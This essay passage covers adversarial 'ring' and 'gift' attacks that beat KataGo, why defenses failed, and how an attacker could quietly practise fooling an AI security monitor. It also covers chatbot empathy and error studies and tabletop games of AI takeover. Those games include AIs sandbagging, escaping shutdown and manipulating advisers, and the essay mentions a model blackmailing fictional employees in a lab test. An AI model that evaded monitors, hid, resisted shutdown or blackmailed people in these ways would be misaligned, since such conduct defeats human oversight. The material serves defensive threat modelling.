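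Training also rewards good results on average, which hides rare failures. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games with a vulnerable ring, and one game in 10,000 has such a ring. Its overall win rate is 0.9999 × 99% + 0.0001 × 3%, or about 98.99%. Fixing the weakness would raise that by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost any small improvement in the opening would raise it as much. But against an opponent who can bring about a ring in every game, the same program would win only 3% of the time.

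Game theorists have proved that idealized forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical forms have no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trained only to beat its own latest version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would beat the previous one, but another opponent could still exploit it.

Self-play doesn't explain why Go programs have trouble with rings in particular. David Wu, who developed KataGo, had already noticed that programs of this type misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, though apparently nobody had used the flaw to win. He suggested an explanation involving convolutions, a network design that analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Such a network might learn a local shortcut for deciding whether a group is alive, and the shortcut might fail on large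 or unusual shapes. For instance, if information about an eye spreads from stone to stone, it could travel around a ring in both directions, and the network could count one eye as two.

More search doesn't solve the problem, because the search relies on the same network. The network's first suggestion was also poor in the case of move 37, but its estimates of later positions were sound. When it faces a ring, it neglects the saving move and also misjudges the positions that follow if that move isn't played. The search therefore has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture itself, and the adversary can delay the capture by giving its surrounding groups more empty points to fill.

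### Three defenses and a gift of two stones

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses meant to repair such a flaw, and all of them failed against newly trained attackers. Go should be an easy place to make such a repair, because the programs are far stronger than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and the researchers knew exactly which mistake they wanted to remove.

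The KataGo project had begun the first defense itself in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring already in danger. It later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 was losing every game in some tests. But after further training, the adversary could beat the repaired network almost half of the time, using a slightly different ring. KataGo's developers added more positions, and Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which made larger rings and won 56% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024.

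The "gift" attack, which worked against the December 2023 network without using rings, exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo plays a needless stone, which lets the adversary capture two. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it. The adversary uses the extra turn to bring a large dead group back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a marker on each move that the rule forbids. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even if it could have recaptured. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues treat as enough for superhuman play, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

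For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final program lost only a few percent of games to any attack it had trained on. The adversary from the last round still beat it, again using a ring, and so did another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. People can hardly tell these rings apart and find them all equally easy to defend, but the network apparently learned each kind as a separate case.

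The third defense tested Wu's idea about convolutions. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it only on its own games. It reached roughly the level of the best humans but lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the ring attack, so convolutions can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, although the weakness might also be a property of deep learning in general.

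The table collects the main results. One figure, the 27%, comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-written positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
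| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
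| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made the programs harder to beat. Nobody has repeated the original 97% win rate against a defended program at 4,096 visits or more, and the new adversary that attacked the nine-round version hardly ever won once that program searched more deeply. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. But each attacker had to find only one gap, and needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train its victim, 6% for the gift attack.

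*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis of December 2025, still uses the KataGo attack as a leading example of how a bad player can trick a strong one. KataGo has changed a lot since Tseng and colleagues last tested it. The project released official support for transformer networks in July 2026, began switching its self-play to them in late August, and now rates one as its strongest network. There seems to be no published test of whether the ring attack beats these networks. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that they can withstand it, but it is weak evidence because that program had never trained on positions with endangered rings.

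### Whether KataGo is superhuman

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players could beat the best ones. The argument has some force, because few people would still call a champion the best player in the world if he lost to an intermediate amateur nine times out of ten. KataGo fails a similar test proposed by Tseng and colleagues, under which a program is robust by human standards only if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid.

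"Superhuman" usually refers to results against opponents who are trying to play well. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering how to beat it. Pelrine learned the method from a program trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo, so his wins are only partly a human achievement.

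We also don't know how a human champion would fare against the same kind of search, because nobody can freeze a copy of a champion, play millions of games against it and keep whatever works. Such a search might find strange positions in which every professional goes wrong. The early corner invasion suggests that the whole profession can share a misjudgment for generations. But a champion would probably notice the trick after one or two losses, while the frozen network kept losing the same way for a thousand games.

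A stricter standard from game theory is exploitability, which is how far a player's worst result falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. A perfect player who took black and white equally often would score at least 50% against anyone. KataGo scored 2.7% against the ring attack, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, and a better attack might show that it is higher. No human plays perfectly either, and nobody has measured a human's exploitability.

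In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, also won a series against KataGo, two games to one, apparently without any such trick but with a two-stone handicap and extra time. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result surprising and encouraging. When Shin was 18 and had lost to another program, Aju News quoted him doubting that his generation of professionals could win against AI. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received the handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

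The same newspaper put the handicap at about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), the third by 11.5. KataGo thus gained about 12 points on him in the second game and about 5 in the third. Those gains may exaggerate its superiority, since a player who is ahead can give up points for safety. As in the chess games at material odds, a head start and slow play let a person hold off a more skillful opponent.

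Shin's method also differed from Pelrine's. He opened the second game with a long, well-studied corner sequence that used up much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and he won the third by avoiding fights. According to Yangcheng Evening News, strong players avoid fighting a program because when it leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, they assume it has already calculated a reply. They are usually right, but when the group forms a ring, the program leaves it undefended because it has misevaluated the position. An opponent who trusted the program's evaluation would never try to capture the group.

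KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play good Go, but it loses to some weak strategies that an amateur could beat. For a threat model, this weakness matters as much as the strength, because an attacker can choose those strategies.

### Planning around a blind spot

Suppose the water company buys an AI monitor to detect break-ins, and the best human testers it can hire fail to get past it. This would not show that the monitor is safe, because human testers try what people would try, and experts used KataGo for several years without discovering how to beat it. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could run thousands of practice break-ins in private, starting with an older and weaker version, until a strange pattern of traffic got through. The attacker might not need the same product, since the ring attack transferred from one Go program to others, and Wang and colleagues warn that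 someone could develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one. If all four hundred towns use the same monitor, one pattern would work in every town.

The officer can run the same kind of automated search first and fix the flaws it finds, though the history of KataGo suggests that similar gaps will remain. She could also add a simple, different check, such as a mechanical valve that limits the pressure whatever the software does. A second safeguard can be much less capable than the first and still be valuable if it has different blind spots. For example, an amateur watching KataGo could have pointed out that its ring of stones was about to be captured.

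People might be able to stop a hostile superintelligence with a silly trick like the ring attack, but the Go researchers had advantages that defenders in an emergency would lack. They had a frozen copy of the program, fixed rules, and as many games as they wanted. Even with the adversary's games to learn from, Pelrine failed more than 20 times with one version of the ring attack before it worked against KataGo at 512 visits. His attempts at the gift attack succeeded only when KataGo did almost no search. Developers should look for such weaknesses while they still control the system and can tolerate thousands of failures. They would also have to guard what they find carefully, because it could help criminals misuse the system.

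Defenders should not expect an AI to make a film villain's mistakes either, such as gloating, losing his temper or overreaching. A Go program that is ahead may give up points that a person would fight for, because it maximizes its chance of winning rather than its margin. Spectators sometimes mistook such moves by AlphaGo for weakness. KataGo's estimate of a 99% chance of winning just before a disaster resembles arrogance, but no insult or flattery would have produced it. Threat models that depend on provoking an AI, exhausting it or waiting for it to lose its nerve are based on human weaknesses.

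Distraction, though, worked on KataGo in a way a human player would recognize. In one of Pelrine's wins over the program, he threatened to capture some other stones just before KataGo's last chance to save the ring. KataGo let him take them and then played elsewhere, when it could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside. The website's commentary suggests that the final threat needs to look like an ordinary valuable move. Resemblances like this have to be found by testing, and they may not last. Tseng and colleagues propose defenses that update a program while an attacker is still probing it. A future agent that learned from each defeat might fall for a trick only once, so a defender who had found one weakness would need its first use to be decisive.

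## Language models and the cold, logical robot of science fiction

Before anyone could talk to a capable AI, most people knew AI from films and television. The typical robot in them reasons perfectly and calculates instantly, but has trouble with feelings, jokes and figures of speech. The first popular chatbots had nearly the opposite strengths, and the models of 2026 differ from both.

### HAL, Data and C-3PO

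In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and beats an astronaut at chess. It speaks in the same level voice when it discusses the game and when it refuses to let a man back on board. Data, an android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, does enormous calculations in his head but has no emotions for most of the series. He takes idioms literally, and in one episode he studies with a simulated comedian but still can't tell a joke well.

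The blog TechnoLlama groups Data with the many fictional machines that are almost human but a little faster, and that often want to become more human, like Pinocchio. It also suggests that writers limit their machines for the sake of the plot. If a ship's computer could work out every possible course of a battle, the crew would have nothing to do, so most computers in *Star Trek* are less useful than a 2026 language model.

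In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist John Scalzi gives another explanation. Screenwriters had no real AI to copy, he says, so they copied the monsters of legend, most of which had once been human. The Terminator is a golem, and the machines of *The Matrix* feed on people like vampires. Data is easy to describe in similar terms, as a brilliant officer without emotions. He is also as literal-minded as older machines, so he combines the human-genius picture with mechanomorphism.

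Older software gave people some reason to expect a machine like Star Trek's Data. Programmers had to write out every step as an exact rule. They could do this for arithmetic and, with more effort, for chess, but nobody could write rules for comforting a friend.

The fictional machines are less cold than their reputation. HAL reports a fault in a working part, reads the astronauts' lips when they discuss switching it off, and, as one of them disconnects it, tells him that it is afraid. Scalzi points out that the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars* escapes from enemy soldiers by hiding in a closet and then lying to them.

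### Warm text and wrong sums

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared its answers with doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of July 2026, describes the experiment. Clinicians who didn't know which answers were which rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's as empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of comparisons. Another early experiment, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, had a similar result, even though columnists write sympathetically for a living.

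The same models often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers or count the letters in a word. In 2024 Google's AI search assistant recommended putting glue on pizza, apparently because it had treated a joke on the forum Reddit as real advice.

Both the warmth and the mistakes came from training. A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, which includes millions of condolences, love letters, jokes and advice columns. Idioms that would baffle Data are especially easy to predict, because their words nearly always appear together. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate polite, sympathetic answers highly.

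Imitation works less well for arithmetic. There are 81 million ways to pair one four-digit number with another, so a model will never have seen most of the products and needs a reliable procedure. For example, 4,271 × 3,846 equals 16,426,266. A rough estimate gives the first two digits, and 1 × 6 gives the last. But the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits, plus whatever carries over from six more. A person would write these down. An early chat model usually answered without writing out any working, and often got the digits at both ends right and the middle ones wrong. The computer running the model performed billions of exact multiplications to produce each word, but the model couldn't use them to multiply the two numbers.

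Scalzi reasonably concluded that the chatbots of 2024 were less intelligent than a chicken, though with a better vocabulary. He wrote that Claude would never think of C-3PO's trick with the closet unless the tactic was already in its data. On this view, an AI could charm people but could not plan to deceive them.

### Tests of emotional understanding

Psychologists also gave chatbots the tests they use on people. *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) used a scale that describes 20 emotional scenes and asks how the people in them would feel. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on the same scale, while French men averaged 56 and French women 59.

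The chatbots scored close to the maximum of 100, but the scoring favors people who write a lot. According to *How Is Emotional Awareness Related to Emotion Regulation Strategies*, an answer earns two points for a vague feeling such as "bad", three for naming an emotion, four for a mixture of emotions, and five if the two people in the scene have different mixtures. If the scene is a friend winning a prize that you both wanted, somebody who writes "I'd feel bad" gets two points. A chatbot that describes you as disappointed but pleased for your friend, and your friend as proud but a little guilty, gets five. The first person may understand the scene equally well but not enjoy writing.

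The scale also includes questions about how "you" would feel. *The plasticity of ChatGPT's mentalizing abilities* replaced "you" with a person who has a particular personality disorder, because ChatGPT does not report emotions of its own. These questions, too, were therefore about somebody else's feelings.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five multiple-choice tests, a format that does not reward long answers. Some questions ask what a person in a short story is most likely to feel, and others ask what would help, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people on whom psychologists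 had first tried out the tests, many of them students.

The models may have seen some of the questions before, since the full lists for several of the tests are online. Memory is a less likely explanation for the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests and 467 people each took both versions of one test. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's versions, but scores on some tests differed widely between versions. On a test about handling bad situations, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT's version, while on a test about mixed emotions they scored 68% and 47%. ChatGPT could therefore write believable emotional situations but could not control how hard they were.

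A high score on these tests also means agreeing with the experts and psychological theories that define the right answers. Schlegel and colleagues warn that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer scored as correct might be wrong in another culture.

### Who seems to care

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) tested how much the empathy people see in an answer depends on who they think wrote it. Each of 1,454 Americans read one of 65 forum questions from the 2023 experiment, with an answer by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The researchers told each participant, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written the answer, and the participant rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

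| Actual writer | Participants thought a doctor wrote it | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Believing that a chatbot had written an answer lowered people's rating of it by about 0.3 points, but they rated the answers ChatGPT actually wrote about a full point higher than the doctors'. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves would therefore reduce the effect of their warmth without removing it, at least in a single written exchange.

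Eleven assistants who didn't know that any of the answers came from a chatbot then rated the wording. ChatGPT's answers did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings, offer reassurance and refer back to what the patient had written. The largest difference was that the doctors seemed rushed. ScienceAlert's *ChatGPT Scored Higher on a Medical Quiz Than a Real Human Doctor* reports that the doctors' answers in the original experiment averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Part of ChatGPT's apparent kindness may therefore have come from the length of its answers, as with its persuasiveness in the debating contests. The doctors were also volunteers answering strangers online, and Ruben and colleagues caution that they probably write differently to their own patients.

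Other comparisons were less favorable to AI. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel rated the doctors slightly higher than the chatbot for empathy when the messages asked for general information. When the messages asked for help with a medical decision, the panel rated the doctors "mostly trustworthy" 49.5% of the time and the chatbot 11.7% of the time. Empathy scores also varied between models. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored 3.64 for empathy, the doctors 3.13 and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 3.11.

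These experiments all measure cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, and not affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Cognitive empathy matters more for a threat model, because a fraudster who can tell that a night-shift worker is lonely can exploit that without sharing the feeling. But affective empathy may restrain a human fraudster, and the tests do not measure whether a model has any similar restraint. They also do not measure how well a model follows someone's feelings through weeks of conversation, when people hint, change their minds and contradict themselves.

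### Theorems and coffee mugs

The chatbots' weakness at mathematics did not last. Companies trained newer models to write out their working before answering, which let them keep track of carried digits, and rewarded them for correct results in mathematics and programming. Many models can also write and run a short program to do a sum. By the end of 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs for the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Scalzi's view that an AI could not plan a deception is also out of date, since by then Claude had blackmailed fictional employees in a laboratory test.

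The same generation of models still makes mistakes that a child would avoid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts.

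The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a more generous measure that gives a model four tries and counts its successes, so they could solve these problems, but not every time.

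An error rate of a few percent can matter a great deal to an agent, because a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with these scores could still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step has a 97% chance of success and nothing catches the errors, a 23-step task will fail slightly more often than it succeeds (0.97²³ ≈ 0.496). An agent that checks its own work would do better if it can spot its mistakes.

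The exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The best models would probably score above 97% on easy questions chosen at random. People make slips too, and a tired person might well miscount the mugs.

Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and Rojas reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so questions with images produced, on average, at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers as questions without them. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. That makes sense if the model misperceives the picture at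 the start, for example by seeing five mugs when there are six, because any further reasoning would rely on the wrong count.

Two other tests from autumn 2026 also found that vision is a weak point. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models originally tested failed 61.8% of the counting problems on all three attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles, attributing 53% to misperceiving something visible in the picture, 41% to missing something the picture only implied, and 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. In puzzles about what people in a picture know or intend, the most common cause of failure was a missed visual cue. A model may therefore overlook a feeling on someone's face even if it can explain that feeling well when someone describes it in words.

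Data, too, would find it easier to prove a theorem than to recognize embarrassment. But he would never miscount the mugs, and he could not have written ChatGPT's letters to worried patients.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such mixtures "strange intelligence", in contrast to "familiar intelligence", which resembles our own. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue against the common assumption that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with narrow AI below people, human-level AI beside them and superintelligence above.

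Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind may do well with some and badly with others. Ranking two minds on a single scale requires deciding how much each ability counts, and they argue that every such decision is arbitrary.

Whether an AI or a person scores higher overall can depend on the weight given to each ability. Suppose an AI scores 99 at proving theorems and 60 at counting things in pictures, while a person scores 10 and 100. With equal weights, the AI wins by 79.5 to 55. If counting makes up 80% of the total, the person wins by 82 to 67.8. Someone choosing a research assistant would weight the two abilities equally, while someone choosing a lifeguard would give counting the larger share.

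Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because people also have an odd collection of talents. They learn languages easily but do logic slowly, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which also solve many kinds of problem, should not be the standard instead. An IQ test is no better, because a high score may indicate wider abilities in people, but an AI can score well without having them.

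Researchers have long known how to alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-recognition program gives it an absurd label. Some critics concluded that such programs understand nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody takes as proof that people are stupid. A mistake that no child would make would place a system below children if intelligence had a single scale, but without one it shows only that the system has a blind spot.

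This is a convincing warning against drawing large conclusions from one error. But an error is still evidence about the task where it happened and about similar tasks. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones did not make it a weak player in general, but it decided the games in which an opponent built a ring. Many errors of different kinds would also gradually count against a claim of general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they write that errors do not settle the matter "on their own".

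The choice of weights also doesn't matter if a system is better than people at everything, because it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Superintelligence, which by definition exceeds people in nearly all areas, comes close to this, so the idea makes sense even without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that such a system is unlikely, because they expect people to stay ahead at some tasks as long as AI works differently from a brain, however good it becomes at the rest.

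The philosopher Susan Schneider has warned that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may wait for the humanlike stage as their signal to prepare. An AI might become dangerous while it still fails at simple tasks such as counting mugs.

### Abilities that rise together

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that abilities in language models seem to improve together. In the same few years that models began proving famous theorems, they also got better at jokes and translation and made far fewer obvious mistakes, such as recommending that people eat glue. On Humanity's First Exam, models passed between 18.6% and 92.4% of the question families, and a leading general-purpose model came first, although the questions have nothing to do with advanced mathematics. All six models in the study by Schlegel and colleagues beat the human average on all five tests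 of emotional intelligence. If a single general ability explains these results, one number may describe a model fairly well after all.

HumanSightBench offers a partial test of whether abilities rise together, since it measures 21 separate visual abilities. GPT-6-Astra came first in 11 and tied for first in three. If the abilities were unrelated, each model would come first in only two or three on average, so they seem to be related. But they don't rise strictly together, because GPT-6-Astra was behind another model in the other seven, including the perception of color.

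Even a strong relation would not show that models have one general ability. A company with more computing power, more data and better researchers can improve its models at everything at once, just as a rich country tends to have both better hospitals and better roads, even though improving the hospitals does not improve the roads.

The reply also concerns a different comparison from the one that Chilson and Schwitzgebel make. A simple formula separates the two:

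s = g − d

Here s is a model's score on a task, g is the model's general level, and d is how difficult the task is for models. When a company releases a better model, g rises and every score rises with it. The list of difficulties can still be nothing like the human one, so that proving a theorem is easier for the model than counting mugs. A strange intelligence can therefore have abilities that rise together.

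Schlegel and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much models differ from people in which questions they find hard. Across 105 questions about emotions, the share of people who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of models that did. Squared, that is about 0.21, so human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty for models, though chance variation in the scores would lower this figure somewhat. The models agreed with one another much more closely. Models learned about emotional advice from people, so the match might be weaker on tasks such as judging distances in a photograph.

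The reply is strongest as a forecast. Failures at multiplication, letter-counting and the advice about pizza each looked permanent for a while, but developers largely fixed them all within a few years. Anyone who cites a particular failure as proof that AI will stay harmless should expect that failure to disappear. Researchers will keep finding new failures as long as they look, so their lists alone can't show whether the gaps are shrinking. The drop from 97% to 86% on questions chosen to be troublesome suggests that, outside vision, the gaps in the best models are already fairly small.

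### The pump agent in three disguises

If the security officer at the water company imagines a cold robot, she will expect to recognize it by its manner. She might tell the night shift to be wary of stilted messages and to relax when a caller jokes or asks after somebody's sick child, though a chatbot could have written friendly messages like these in 2022. She might even hope to disable the agent with a paradox, as Captain Kirk does with computers in the original *Star Trek*, but a language model given the sentence "this sentence is false" will write about it and go on working.

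An officer whose knowledge of language models dates from 2023 would make the opposite mistake. She would train the crew to resist flattery but leave the control software unchanged, assuming that a model that can't multiply can't find a flaw in code either.

If she imagines a genius, she will look for a genius's weaknesses, such as tactlessness, vanity or boredom with routine. She will also let the agent read the pressure gauges unsupervised, although reading a dial from a photograph is close to the kind of task that 2026 models do least reliably.

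She would do better to measure the agent one task at a time, with different standards for routine work and attacks. For routine work, she needs to know how often the agent fails, because a single misread gauge could flood a street. She could show it several hundred photographs of the company's gauges, several times each, and count the errors. For an attack, she needs to know whether the agent can ever succeed, because once may be enough. If it breaks into a copy of the control system once in 500 attempts, she shouldn't be reassured that its average success rate is only 0.2%.

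She should not treat an agent's poor eyesight as a defense. An agent that misreads a photograph of a dial can get the same pressure as a number from an electronic sensor, and a hostile one would presumably look for the sensor. A second model may also be a poor check on the first one's readings. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed a puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. For now, an employee who walks past and looks at the dial is a better check.

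The officer would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model. Language models went from failing at long multiplication in 2023 to writing computer-checked proofs in advanced mathematics in 2026, so last year's test results may not hold for the version now running the pumps.

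## People playing the part of superhuman AI in tabletop exercises

Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, so people preparing for one sometimes run tabletop exercises. Participants play governments, companies and sometimes an AI in a developing crisis, and a referee decides what their actions achieve. When the AI is superintelligent, a clever person stands in for it, so anyone who plans around the results needs to know how much this distorts them.

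### An afternoon as a rogue AI

The best-known exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues that the project published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might take over AI research within a few years and then escape human control. The scenario draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, and groups in several countries have since played it.

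*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, outlines the rules of a later version. The game starts when an American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months, during which AI keeps improving. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. A session lasts three to four hours, so it can cover about two years at most.

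Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, describes in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* how he played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and the roll went badly for humanity. His character would put preserving itself ahead of doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose, though it wasn't evil. In each round it became more capable, including at training still more powerful AIs. Adler admits that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that a real one could probably improve on all his plans.

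Rolling dice to set the AI's values means nobody has to assume that it resents its makers, which is one error of the human-genius picture. The player still has to imagine what a mind with those values would do, and the results vary widely. In one session, the AIs all had bad values but refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to control them. In another, the Western AI had good values but kept announcing that it was performing below its real ability. The other players, who could not see its values, were horrified and assumed it was hostile. The AI's player said afterward that the aim was a smooth transition.

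### Easy wins for both sides

The humans easily won one variant of the exercise, in which the US president was very worried about AI and unusually competent, and led an international agreement to pause its development. The AIs easily won another, in which China's government was the worried and competent one and the other human players acted much as people expect their real counterparts to.

The difference seems to have come mainly from the two countries' bargaining positions. The United States had the most computing power, so when it proposed the pause, China gained from almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, the American government and the leading company did not fear a takeover, and China had nothing to offer them. That game also started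 only about nine months before superintelligence, and one organizer thought China could have played more boldly. A reader who knows only that the AI won can learn little from that about how clever an AI has to be to win.

In the second variant, the AIs won largely through persuasion. Every important person had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited any conflict between people. A participant in both games doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive. The experiments described earlier give this doubt some support, since AI moved people's opinions by several points but most of the effect faded within months. However, those experiments did not test advisers whom people consult every day.

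In a session in Washington, D.C., the AI rebelled openly, and the players agreed to switch off AI systems all over the world, but they still lost. The shutdown took months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them search for it. In a discussion at the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to outmaneuver everyone. Nobody played out that last part of the defeat, so it rested on the players' shared opinion about what a superintelligence could do.

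Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, describes another game, which ended well. He played the head of OpenAI until he lost a power struggle on a die roll, and then played Elon Musk. He attributes the good ending to another roll, which gave the AIs values close to true morality. The players had agreed on a pause, but he thought it was too loose to have worked, and he expected that AIs with bad values would have prevented a stricter one.

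Many of these games end with one person, rather than an AI, taking over the world, according to the notes for the Win-Win podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*. In Yudkowsky's older and much narrower AI-box role-play, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to talk another person into letting it out.

### A game without an AI player

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop AI. Researchers from three universities designed the game to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, a research center at Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

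Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results at once. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that builds it rolls a die to determine whether it is safe.

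The facilitators saw some patterns repeatedly across the games. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and in quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The best results came when players recognized the problem early, built up trust over several years of game time, and signed a treaty with strict verification. Over the four years, the facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

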